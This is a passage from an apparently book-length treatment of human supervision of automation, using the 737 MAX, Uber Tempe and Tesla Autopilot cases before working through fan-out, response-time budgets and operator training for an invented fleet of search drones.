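The evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same plane with the same faulty sensor from Denpasar to Jakarta. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report from Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), describes both flights in detail.

On the first flight, the captain handed control to the first officer, then compared the instruments and saw that his own were wrong. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned that the plane was diving, and the first officer found the controls "too heavy to hold back". The captain cut off the trim motor, then switched it on again. When the problem returned, he cut the motor off again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely. But in the maintenance log the captain reported only the airspeed and altitude warnings and a related light. He did not mention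 the trim or the cutout switches, so the next crew started without knowing that cutting off the trim motor had helped.

The next morning, MCAS activated more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The captain kept trimming the nose back up. He had asked the first officer to carry out the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer did not do so and took about four minutes to find the checklist. The captain then handed him control. In one activation MCAS moved the trim from 5.4 units to 3.4, and the first officer restored only 0.2. The force on the control column eventually reached 103 pounds (46 kg), and the plane was still descending. When investigators recreated the fault in a simulator, one participant called the controls "too heavy" after two full activations without correction.

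The same equipment failed in the same way on both flights, but only the first crew survived. Differences between the crews therefore mattered, though two flights are too few to establish which mattered most. The first crew had a third pilot, who was off duty, and its captain probably knew that mechanics had just replaced the sensor. The first officer on the second flight had a record of trouble with checklists and aircraft handling, which Lion Air had addressed with extra briefings and rehearsal. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure credits the off-duty pilot with telling the crew what to do, while KNKT gives the captain more credit. If the committee is right, the successful response came from a larger crew than the design assumed.

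The Ethiopian crash is evidence that simply telling pilots about the fault is not enough. In November 2018 the FAA had ordered an addition to the flight manual, with a description of the symptoms and instructions to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The Ethiopian crew used the switches after the second MCAS activation, but the nose was still trimmed down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. Based on the flight data, someone appears to have turned the switches back on about 32 seconds before impact, and MCAS activated again. The captain had more than 5,500 hours on 737s but had reportedly not trained on the airline's MAX simulator.

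AIN's *French BEA Concurs with NTSB on Gaps in ET Max Crash Report* (2023) reports that French and American investigators both thought Ethiopia's final report, which blamed MCAS, paid too little attention to the crew's performance. They may be right, but poor performance by one crew would not justify Boeing's assumption, which was about ordinary trained pilots. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, described the problem as a gap between what Boeing and the FAA had assumed crews would do and what they did, according to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019). Indonesian investigators said the assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines, according to The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019), so another manufacturer following the same guidelines could have made the same mistake.

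### Training as a term of sale

When pilots move from one version of an airliner to another, the FAA decides how much extra training they need. Level B training is given on a computer or in a classroom, without a simulator. Boeing wanted no more than Level B for pilots moving from the 737 NG to the MAX, because simulator time is expensive and scarce. In January 2020 there were only 34 full-motion MAX simulators worldwide, and American Airlines had one for its 4,200 Boeing 737 pilots.

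Boeing committed to this early, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In December 2011 it agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if Southwest's pilots could not fly the two versions interchangeably. The committee estimates that Boeing could have owed nearly $400 million, including payments for planes Southwest had only an option to buy. In July 2014 Boeing announced in a press release that NG pilots would not need a simulator course. The FAA did not make even a provisional decision until August 2016.

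The training target then influenced decisions about the plane. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing staff discussed how to present MCAS to regulators. According to the meeting summary, calling it a new function might mean "greater certification and training impact". Boeing presented it as an extension of an existing trim system, so the FAA gave it less scrutiny. The committee also found that the target contributed to Boeing's decision to leave out a synthetic airspeed indicator, a safety feature that might have required simulator training. After the FAA had certified the MAX, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 talked one airline out of requiring simulator sessions.

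The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and it often reads like a prosecution. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the staff that Level B was "a design objective" but that he had always been confident of getting it and did not remember MCAS as a threat to it. But an e-mail he sent in May 2013 listed adding MCAS among the risks to the training target. The contract and e-mails are good evidence that Boeing designed around the target, but weaker evidence that simulator training would have saved either flight, since a session with the wrong scenario might have taught crews little about this failure.

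An engineer would normally work out what a failure demands of the crew, then decide what training the crew needs. Boeing decided on the training first, and its analysis of failures had to fit that decision. In January 2020, Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

MCAS was predictable to anyone who had read its rules. The software in the car that killed Elaine Herzberg was not, because it recognised objects with models trained on data. On the night of 18 March 2018, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when one of Uber's test cars hit her. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with an operator behind the wheel. The safety board's 2019 report on the crash gives the sequence:

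| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classes her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classes her as unknown, partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classes her as a bicycle again, now fully in the car's path, and a one-second delay on braking begins |
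| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the car begins to slow |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The software never classed her as a pedestrian because its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path.

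Uber had added the one-second delay, which it called action suppression, because false alarms were making the cars brake hard. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, to avoid conflicts between the two systems. The operator was supposed to intervene when needed. But the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about four metres away, which was far too late for anyone to react. By a rough calculation, full braking on a dry road starting 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the speed at impact to under 20 miles per hour. The design therefore depended on the operator noticing Herzberg without help from the car.

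The operator of the Uber test car was streaming a television programme on a phone and looked up about a second before the crash. Until October 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to log events. It then gave both jobs to one person, with no colleague to notice a lapse. This change to the operating concept made the assumption of constant attention less plausible. Bainbridge had warned about the limits of vigilance 35 years before the crash.

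The safety board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators, and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings. Uber could therefore have checked its assumption on every trip, and a few hours of video might have shown that it was false. A second operator might also have prevented the crash, though the board's findings don't show how often two-person crews stayed alert.

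### Supervisory control sold to the public

Uber could choose, train and discipline its operators, but a carmaker that sells driver assistance gives the supervisor's job to whoever buys the car. Tesla's Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible. Despite its name, the package sold as "Full Self-Driving Capability" was also driver assistance when Kahn and colleagues examined it in 2024. They point out that drivers often learn about such features by using them or from notes that arrive with a software update, and that nobody tests the drivers. Research they cite suggests that untrained drivers can start misusing these systems after a few trips.

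Drivers who know a system's limits may still stop paying attention. Shortly before the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, Tesla's president at the time, Jon McNeill, tried the system and wrote in an e-mail that he had driven past exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls". He added that this was not a recommended use. Few drivers can have had better access to information about the system's limits, so his example suggests that clearer manuals would not solve the problem.

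The U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined nearly a thousand crashes in which Autopilot was reportedly in use. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse" seemed to play a part, and concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. These counts do not show whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving, because that comparison would require comparable figures for distance and road type. NHTSA's description of the misuse as foreseeable is more relevant here, because a company cannot base its safety case on drivers watching the road if it can predict that many of them will stop.

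In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles and sent them a software update. The update made the alerts more prominent, added checks when a driver switches on Autosteer, the steering function, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. It required no training, and drivers could skip the written summary and ignore some of the new safety features. In April 2024 NHTSA opened another investigation, this one into the update. When Kahn and colleagues published their study that November, it was still unclear whether the changes had worked.

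Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users. These would help with drivers who misunderstand what the car can do, but probably not with those who understand it and get bored. The car has to detect when these drivers stop paying attention and respond early enough. Driverless taxi services avoid the problem by not relying on the passenger. Remote staff help when a car gets stuck, and the company can select and train them, but it still has to find out how quickly they respond when several cars need help at once.

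### Checking an assumed response

In each of these cases, a company relied on a human response that it had not tested under realistic conditions. Boeing measured reactions to a failure without its other symptoms, and Uber relied on one person to stay attentive through long, uneventful drives. Tesla had not tested how the full range of users would respond, or how their habits would change once they trusted the product. Even a well-run simulator test of reaction time would have caught only Boeing's mistake.

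The NTSB made seven recommendations after the MAX crashes. It wanted manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure before assuming that pilots would respond correctly, and to redesign the plane, the procedures or the training where pilots might not. It asked the FAA to develop methods for validating such assumptions and then require their use. It also wanted aircraft to show pilots which action to take first when several alerts sound together. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already concluded in 2002 that engineers had no way to estimate the probability of human error with a given design.

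Part of this testing is harder with learned systems because their failures are harder to list in advance. Boeing's engineers could have traced a bad sensor reading through the plane's systems and listed every warning it would produce, but nobody at Uber could have listed all the ways its software might misclassify a woman with a bicycle. Testers can still measure whether operators notice when the machine behaves oddly, but they have to use many varied failures, including some the operators have not practised.

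People in a simulator usually expect something to go wrong, so they are likely to react faster than a crew surprised on a routine flight. Even so, one Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react. Designers should therefore treat reaction times from announced tests as optimistic when they work out how many seconds an operator has or give the operator numerical credit in a safety case.

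## How is an operating concept turned into design requirements?

A requirement is a checkable statement about a system, such as "the alarm sounds at least 20 seconds before the drone reaches an obstacle". A concept of operations contains few such statements. It may explain that one operator watches several drones and helps when one gets into trouble, but engineers can't build or test that until they know how many drones, what kind of trouble and how much time the operator has. For the 737 MAX, Boeing settled the training first and then made its failure analysis fit that training. To avoid that mistake, designers start with the situations the crew and the machine will face, and work out from them what the machine must do alone, what the screen must show, how many people the job takes and what they must have practised.

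An invented example illustrates the steps. A mountain rescue service wants one operator to supervise several drones searching for a missing hiker. Each drone flies its own route, and a learned detector marks anything in the drone's camera images that might be a person. All figures for these drones are illustrative.

### Scenarios with times in them

The designers begin by writing out the missions, including ones that go wrong. For the drones, these might be a search on a clear afternoon, a lost radio link, a bank of fog, a detector that marks every boulder as a person, and two sightings at the same moment. For each scenario, they need to record the first sign of trouble, who could notice it, what that person would do, and how long before someone or something is harmed. Scenarios written as stories often leave out the times, which are needed for later calculations.

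Much of the material has to come from people who already do the job. McDermott and colleagues recommend interviewing these experts, sorting the interview notes by theme, and writing requirements from the sorted notes. They suggest at least three to five experts for each role, so that one person's experience doesn't skew the result. A system with a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager would therefore take at least nine interviews of about 90 minutes each. They also provide general requirements from the research literature, which designers adapt to their own system. For example, one general requirement is that a machine should direct attention to important cues. If a searcher explains that a shape beside a stream deserves a closer look because lost people tend to follow water, designers can make that requirement specific by specifying that the screen must show the terrain around each sighting.

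Experts know today's work, though, and have no experience supervising a machine that doesn't exist yet. McDermott and colleagues have the interviewer describe the planned machine early in the interview, which helps, but the experts' answers are then partly guesses. These answers are good material for scenarios but a poor basis for estimating reaction times.

### Dividing up the work

The next step is function allocation. A traditional approach, associated with a report by the psychologist Paul Fitts, is to list what people do better and what machines do better, then assign tasks accordingly. With the drones, the machine would probably fly and scan images, and the operator would judge the sightings.

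Dividing tasks according to lists of what people and machines do well gives a reasonable first draft, but Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025) explain why it needs revision in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a NASA paper on electric aircraft that take off vertically. The lists treat human ability as fixed, when much of it depends on the design. For instance, the Fitts report found only that people are poor passive monitors, so an operator who has something to do may monitor quite well. The lists also consider the person and the machine separately, leaving out how they affect each other.

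Handing a task to a machine can even create work. If the machine has the authority to act but a person is responsible for the outcome, that person has to monitor it. Neogi and colleagues give the example of an automatic hover mode, which designers proposed because some of these aircraft are hard to control as they slow down to land. Depending on when the mode engages and how much it does, the pilot may have to check the displays often to know what the aircraft is doing. Similarly, the machine scans the search drones' images, but the operator is responsible for whether the search finds the hiker, so the designers have to set aside time for checking the detector's results.

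### Who depends on whom

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) argue that dividing up tasks misses the work that people and machines do jointly. Their alternative, interdependence analysis, starts from an ordinary breakdown of the job into small tasks. For each task, the designers list the knowledge, skills and abilities required. They then rate how well each team member could do the task alone, from full ability to none, and how much that member could help another do it. Help can be essential, as when a robot can't lift a heavy load alone, or optional, as when a person makes a robot's guesses more reliable or its work faster.

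The designers then decide which kinds of help to support, and each choice leads to requirements of three types. Observability means that a team member can see what matters about the other's state and surroundings. Predictability means that each can rely on what the other will do next. Directability means that each can influence the other, whether by an order or by a hint. A simplified analysis of the search drones might look like this:

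| Task | The drone alone | The operator's help | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay steady in gusts | Able | None, because the radio link is too slow | The drone stabilises itself |
| Spot a possible person | Unreliable under trees | Makes it more reliable | The operator sees the image and can confirm or reject the sighting |
| Choose where to search next | Able | Makes it more effective | The drone shows its planned route before flying it, and the operator can change it |
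| Send a rescue party | Unable | Essential | The drone reports an accurate position and keeps the person in view |

Johnson and colleagues used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Twenty-six teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot, which had to cross rough ground, drive a car and connect a hose. The organisers added a delay of at least half a second to the link between operator and robot. No operator can balance a robot with that delay, so Johnson's team left balance entirely to the machine and put a great deal of effort into its walking. A person could easily recognise the hose, so the team didn't build software to do it. Either the robot or the operator could position the hand for a grasp, but neither did it reliably, so the team supported both options.

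The team first tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful attempt and playing it back. This failed often, because the robot couldn't detect whether it had hold of the hose and the operator could no longer check. They changed the playback so that it ran step by step and showed each action in advance, but a failure still meant starting again. Finally they let the operator alter, repeat or skip any step. In the five hose runs of the contest, the operator used about 50 of these recordings and intervened in half of them. Eight failed, and the team recovered from all eight. The operator gave 99 per cent of arm commands through a convenient virtual arm, but by the team's account three runs would have failed without the clumsier joint-by-joint control used for the other 1 per cent.

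The team won with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. This is weak evidence for the method, because the people who invented it also built the robot's software, and a contest result can't show whether the method or their programming skill was responsible. The grasping episode is better evidence because the robot, the task and the team stayed the same, although Johnson and colleagues don't give failure rates for the earlier versions. The grasping routines were recorded sequences, not learned behaviour, but engineers still use the method for more recent machines. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) bases its interfaces for authoring and supervising a robot's behaviour on it.

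Every kind of help also takes somebody's time. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) warns that interdependence can overload an operator who has to decide within a fixed period. A table of who helps whom doesn't show this because it leaves out timing. *A Network-Based Framework for Modeling and Analyzing Human–Robot Coordination Strategies* (2025) offers a toolkit that simulates the work over time, so that designers can find the busy moments before paying for a prototype.

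Designers can also check later whether team members help each other as planned. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) defines two actions as interdependent if one agent's action creates a condition that the other's action needs. The help counts as constructive only if it contributes to the goal and the agents aren't just passing the same object back and forth. By that test, an operator who confirms sightings after the drone has flown on isn't part of the detection, even if the allocation table assigns them a role in it.

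### What can go wrong between them

The next step is to look for hazards in each exchange between person and machine. Civil aviation engineers write down how they expect a crew to respond to a failure, but according to Neogi and colleagues, the industry has no well-established document on how to validate those expectations. After the 737 MAX crashes, regulators asked two standards committees to address this, and by May 2025 a subcommittee had begun drafting reports.

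Larwood and colleagues published a method in December 2025 that is meant for systems with learned parts and for an earlier stage of design. It has five steps:

1. Draw a diagram of the activity with separate lanes for the person and the machine, each of which observes, interprets, decides and acts.
2. Mark every point where something one of them does becomes something the other observes.
3. Go through a general list of failures at each point, such as output that is inaccurate or unstable.
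4. Restate each failure in terms of the particular job.
5. Trace its causes back through the diagram and its effects forward.

The analyst also considers whether the operator might use the output as the designer intended, misuse it, abuse it or stop using it.

They apply the method to their imaginary landing-sequence assistant for air traffic controllers. The example was inspired by a real incident in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy, complex workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. A single arrow in the diagram, from the machine's recommendation to the controller's reading of it, yields three possible failures: the sequence keeps changing, the controller can't make sense of it, or the controller takes too long to do so.

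These problems are worth separating because they call for different remedies. If the sequence keeps changing, engineers can have the assistant hold its recommendation until a new one is clearly better. An incomprehensible recommendation needs a different display, and a slow one needs to be simpler or start earlier. An analyst who had written only "controller does not follow advice" might have proposed more training in all three cases. The same analysis would have been useful for the Uber test car, whose software kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg.

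Larwood and colleagues present the method as an addition to established safety analysis and don't claim that their list of failures is complete. They haven't compared it with other methods or tried it on a real system, so nobody knows yet whether it catches hazards that a competent team would otherwise miss.

### Is there time to respond?

Some of the hazards will depend on a person stepping in. For each of these, the designers need a time budget:

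*time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act ≤ time to harm*

The right-hand side is the time from when a sign of trouble reaches the operator to the last moment when acting still helps. If a drone takes two seconds to stop after receiving a command, the right-hand side must exclude those two seconds.

Suppose a search drone gives a warning 12 seconds before the last moment at which the operator can prevent a collision. The operator takes 3 seconds to notice the warning, 4 to understand which drone is in danger and from what, 2 to choose a way round and 2 to send the command. The response takes 11 seconds, leaving one to spare, and a designer might too hastily write "operator avoids collision" in the safety case.

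The first problem with this is that 11 seconds is presumably an average. If response times followed a normal distribution with a mean of 11 seconds and a standard deviation of 2, about 31 per cent of responses would take more than 12 seconds. The budget therefore has to use the time slow operators need on a bad day, and someone has to measure that time.

The other is that the operator has to be free when the warning comes, which depends on how many drones that person is supervising.

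### How many drones can one person supervise?

The usual way to estimate fan-out comes from two computer scientists at Brigham Young University. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the fact that a robot's performance tends to decline when its user ignores it. Neglect time is how long the robot can go without attention before it drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is, roughly, how long the user then needs to put it right. (They prefer the term "interaction effort", because much of the work happens in the user's head and is hard to time.) The estimate is:

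*fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

If a search drone can go 60 seconds without attention and then needs 15 seconds of the operator's time, fan-out is 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5. While the first drone works unattended, the operator can help four others and return to the first just as it needs help again, 75 seconds after the operator last started helping it.

However, the five drones may not all be searching at once. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, count only the robots doing useful work, so the "plus one" holds only if a robot keeps working while its user attends to it. If each drone hovers during those 15 seconds, it searches for 60 seconds out of every 75, and the five together do the work of four.

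Now suppose that the wind rises and the light fades. The drones need help every 30 seconds, and an operator under stress takes 30 seconds to give it, so fan-out falls to 30 ÷ 30 + 1 = 2. Either change alone would have cut it to 3. A service that had planned for five drones per operator would have three too many in the air when neglecting them would be most dangerous.

### Why the numbers have to be measured

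Neglect time depends on the operator as well as the drone, so the drone's maker can't simply print it on a data sheet. Olsen and Wood tried to estimate it by putting simulated robots in mazes and measuring how long each could run before it got stuck. The results consistently overestimated neglect time in actual use, because users saw dead ends coming and stepped in early. Users also didn't trust the robots to work out small problems, and gave them short, easy goals instead.

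So they measured fan-out directly, by giving people far more robots than they could use and counting how many were active on average. Their first volunteers had little reason to try hard, so they held races with cash prizes, with eight people in each group and 18 robots per person. When obstacles covered 35 per cent of the maze, people kept an average of 1.46 robots active if the robots stopped at obstacles, and 5.11 if the robots could plan a way round. When obstacles covered 22 per cent, the average for the planning robots rose to 9.09. In the 35 per cent mazes, the average for these robots fell from 5.11 to 3.97 on a lower-resolution display, where users had to scroll to see the whole maze.

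The same robot thus had a fan-out of about four, five or nine, depending on the screen and the terrain. This makes screen size a safety requirement for anyone who sets a crew's workload, and a fan-out measured on open moorland doesn't justify the same workload in a forest. Speed also affects fan-out, which dropped from 4.44 to 1.62 when Olsen and Wood made one type of robot five times faster. A speed limit is therefore one way to let an operator handle more drones, though it slows the search.

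Real fan-outs may well be lower than these. The simulated robots never crashed, which Olsen and Wood acknowledge would make users trust them more than real ones. In an urban search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found fan-outs of only 2.30 with a robot that could plan and 1.66 with one that couldn't. Olsen and Wood's robots also followed hand-written rules. The arithmetic should apply to machines with learned behaviour too, but the neglect times won't, because they depend on how often that behaviour fails and how much the operator trusts it.

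### The correction for waiting

The formula also rests on an operator who moves on to the next machine the instant it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, point out that machines often have to wait, either because the operator is busy with another or because the operator hasn't realised that anything is wrong. They add this waiting time to the interaction time:

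*fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1*

If a search drone waits an average of 15 seconds for attention, the calm-weather figure falls from 5 to 3 (60 ÷ (15 + 15) + 1). The same wait lowers the figure under stress from 2 to about 1.7, or one drone in practice.

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits in a simulation in which 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four attack drones. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected changes of plan and the other with 13. They used one of four planning aids, ranging from a plain table to software that armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds because the operator was busy and 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed that they needed attention. In the session with 13 changes, the predicted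 fan-out was 36 to 67 per cent lower when the waits were included, depending on the aid.

Even with the most automated aid, the cut was 36 per cent. An aid meant to reduce workload by predicting busy periods and recommending schedule changes did surprisingly badly in the harder session, because its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones.

With three people per aid, the exact percentages mean little, as Cummings and Mitchell more or less concede. They also measured all the waits with four drones, and queues get longer as drones are added, so a designer can't use those waits to predict how ten drones would go. They describe their formula as an upper limit, not a forecast. But they make a good case that failing to notice a problem can add more delay than dealing with it, and the simple formula omits that delay.

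A fan-out of five also keeps the operator busy every second of the shift. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly when operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Each search drone needs 15 seconds of the operator's attention in every 75, so three drones keep the operator busy 60 per cent of the time and four drones 80 per cent. Under stress, one drone takes 50 per cent of the operator's time and two take all of it. A 70 per cent limit therefore allows three drones in calm conditions and one under stress. The correction for waiting gives the same numbers, though this is partly coincidence. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo also found some evidence, in a simulation of operators sharing independent robots, that people may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

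### A warning in a queue

The operator needs 11 of the 12 seconds after a collision warning, so the warning can wait for one second at most. An operator with five drones is always in the middle of a 15-second task. If warnings come at random moments and the operator finishes the current task before turning to them, only about one warning in fifteen will arrive in the last second of a task. The operator will turn to the other 93 per cent too late.

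Hiring more operators so that each handles fewer drones would still leave some warnings answered too late. With three drones each, operators are busy 60 per cent of the time and miss the deadline for about 56 per cent of warnings. With one drone each, they still miss about 19 per cent, because an operator may be studying that drone's images when the warning comes. Better training would not solve the problem either. If practice cut the response time from 11 seconds to 8, an operator with three drones would still miss about 44 per cent of the deadlines.

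An operator who drops everything when a warning sounds can finish the 11 seconds of work within the 12-second window only if reorienting to the new problem takes no more than a second. People do need time to reorient when they switch problems, but Cummings and Mitchell tried to measure how much and could not. Two warnings at once would require 22 seconds of work in the same 12-second window, so the operator could not handle both in time.

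Another possibility is to give the operator more warning. At 10 metres per second, a 12-second warning means detecting a power line from at least 120 metres away. To let the operator finish one task and then respond, the warning would have to come 26 seconds ahead. That requires either a sensor that detects power lines from 260 metres or a speed limit of about 4.6 metres per second, which more than doubles the time it takes to search the same ground. Neither change allows for more than one task in the queue.

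So the drone has to avoid collisions without the operator's permission. Bainbridge reached the same conclusion about fast failures in process plants. Here it follows from the arithmetic, even though the operator's response, considered alone, fitted the budget. With this decision, the engineers also have to show that the avoidance system detects thin wires, in fog as well as in sunshine. If they can't, the service shouldn't fly the drones near wires or in fog.

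### Writing the requirements

Each of these results ends up as something an engineer can build, a manager can staff or an inspector can check:

| Result | Requirement | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| The operator has one second to spare before a collision | The drone avoids obstacles on its own authority and reports afterwards | Authority |
| Three drones keep the operator busy 60 per cent of the time | One operator supervises at most three drones | Crew size |
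| Under stress, one drone takes half of the operator's time | In high wind or poor light, each operator keeps one drone flying and lands the others | Permitted use |
| The detector is unreliable under trees | Each sighting comes with its image, its position and the surrounding terrain | Interface |
| The workload can change in the middle of a search | Operators practise cutting back from three drones to one | Training |

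A rescue service searching with six drones needs two operators in good weather. In bad weather, it needs six operators, or it can keep two operators and ground four of the drones. The rescue service, not the engineers, should choose between these options before the first storm.

The third requirement also needs a trigger, since an overloaded operator may be the last person to notice the overload. The designers could set a wind speed, or have the control station measure how long drones wait for attention. They should also decide what a drone does if it asks a question and gets no answer. Johnson and colleagues describe an earlier robot that asked its operator whether it could drive through an obstacle and decided for itself if no reply came in time. If a drone near a cliff gets no answer, the safest choice is probably to stop and hover.

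The training requirement in the table is only a start, because designers still have to choose which skills to teach and how. Rebensky, Nguyen and colleagues, in *There's no “I” in HAT*, list skills for working with autonomous machines that range from understanding what the machine can do to trusting it the right amount. The calculations also don't replace a trial of the drones and the crew together, which should supply most of the times used in them.

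### Failures that no scenario contains

All of these steps start from situations that somebody thought of, which is a limitation even with conventional machines. Neogi and colleagues cite an analysis of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions played a part in 55 per cent of the incidents, and in over 45 per cent of those cases the crew had no checklist or procedure for the malfunction. So in roughly a quarter of the incidents, the crew had to handle a malfunction without written instructions, even though aviation has been writing them for decades.

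Learned systems are likely to make this worse, and some of their failures won't produce a request for help. If the detector misses a hiker in a grey jacket lying on grey rock, the drone flies on, and its neglect time looks excellent from the control station. One remedy is for the operator to spot-check images that the detector has marked as empty. But if this adds 5 seconds to each interaction, three drones keep the operator busy for 60 of every 80 seconds, or 75 per cent of the time, which is over the limit. The service would then have to drop to two drones per operator or give the checking to someone else.

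Learned systems can also fail together. Olsen and Goodrich's formula works best when the machines need help at different times, but drones that run the same model and fly into the same fog may all need help at once. With three drones, the last one then waits while the operator deals with the other two, which takes 30 seconds in calm conditions and 60 under stress. The designers can prepare for this by requiring that any drone be able to hold a safe position for at least a minute without help, whatever has gone wrong with its detector.

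## What must operators learn, and which training works?

When a drone can hold a safe position for a minute, its operator needs practice to use that time well. The search service's designers already require operators to practise cutting back from three drones to one. To turn requirements like this into a course, the designers need to work out which decisions each task involves, what the operator has to know to make them, how well the operator must perform and how long the skill lasts without practice.

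### From tasks to a syllabus

The designers start with the tasks that the operating concept gives to people. To avoid the kind of rote drills that failed the Patriot crews, they also write down the decisions within each task. For the invented search service, again with illustrative figures, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Task | Decision | What the operator has to know | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
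| Check a sighting | Is it a person? | What the detector mistakes for people; how to use the thermal camera | 36 right out of 40 recorded sightings, half of them false |
| Help a drone that has stopped | Step in now, or let it try again? | How often drones free themselves, and how quickly | Help complete within 15 seconds |
| Cut back from three drones to one | Is it time, and which drone stays up? | Limits for wind and light; which ground is most promising | Two drones on their way home within 60 seconds |
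| Spot-check "empty" images | Which images deserve a second look? | The ground on which the detector tends to miss people | 9 out of 10 hidden figures found |

The standards depend on the design calculations. For instance, the limit of three drones per operator assumes that helping a drone takes 15 seconds. If newly trained operators take 20, the service has to train them further or limit them to two drones each.

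The test must also be long enough to show reliably whether an operator meets the standard. Suppose the service wants operators who judge 90 per cent of sightings correctly. An operator who judges only 70 per cent correctly would still get nine or more right in a ten-image test about 15 per cent of the time. With 40 images and a pass mark of 36, the same operator would pass about once in 400 attempts.

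The designers also have to decide how often to repeat the training. Suppose newly trained operators take 40 seconds on average to cut back to one drone, and become 4 seconds slower with each month they go without practice. After five months, the average operator reaches the 60-second limit. The refresher should come earlier than that, because some operators forget faster than average. To find the real rate of loss, the service will have to retest operators after different lengths of time without practice.

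### What a learned machine adds

Since a learned machine has no rules to teach from, the instructor has to work from test results and operating records. The operator needs to learn several things:

- Where the machine fails. The detector might miss people in grey jackets on grey rock, or mark sheep as people at dusk. The instructor needs a record of its mistakes, sorted by terrain, light and weather.
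- What its confidence signals mean. Suppose that when the detector reports 90 per cent confidence, it has been right 90 times in 100 on open moorland but only 50 times in 100 in woodland. An operator who takes the number at face value will trust it too much among trees.
- How to check it independently. Looking again at the same blurred image, with the detector's box drawn round the shape, isn't much of a check. A thermal camera or a second pass from another angle supplies new evidence.
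- When to take over. An operator who waits too long loses time or a drone, and one who steps in too early may interrupt a drone that was about to free itself.

Experiments have tested ways of teaching most of these, though many of them used programmed automation.

### Letting trainees see the machine fail

Letting trainees experience a machine's mistakes seems to work better than telling them that it makes mistakes. In a 2008 laboratory experiment, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. The researchers measured complacency by recording how much of the relevant information people looked at before accepting the aid's advice. Experiencing rare failures of the aid during training made people significantly less complacent, though they probably remained somewhat complacent. When the aid gave false advice, the people who followed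 it tended to be those who had checked the least information.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, studied a different failure, in which the automation missed a fault and raised no alarm. Some of their 24 participants experienced missed alarms in training, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced the misses relied less on the alarms and made fewer omission errors (failing to act because no alarm sounded). But they were just as complacent about the aid's diagnoses and no less likely to make commission errors (following wrong advice).

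People in this experiment seem to have learned about the particular failure they met without becoming more careful about the machine in general. A learned machine can fail in many ways, so practice with one kind of failure may not prepare its supervisor for the others. An operator who has practised only with hikers the detector missed may look harder at unmarked images but still send a rescue party to a boulder the detector marked as a hiker. Training therefore needs to include both misses and false alarms.

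Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and concluded that complacency and automation bias affect both experts and beginners. They found that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Similarly, wrong suggestions from medical software have since made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

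This is consistent with the experiments with failures in training, which reduced complacency without eliminating it. Those experiments also went beyond simple practice, because a staged failure gives trainees a reason to check a machine that hours of reliable operation would mostly teach them to trust.

Parasuraman and Manzey also found that complacency arises when several tasks compete for the operator's attention. An instructor who teaches one task at a time in a quiet room may therefore never see it. This also means that the operating concept can help reduce complacency. For example, giving each operator two drones instead of three may reduce it more than another day of training would.

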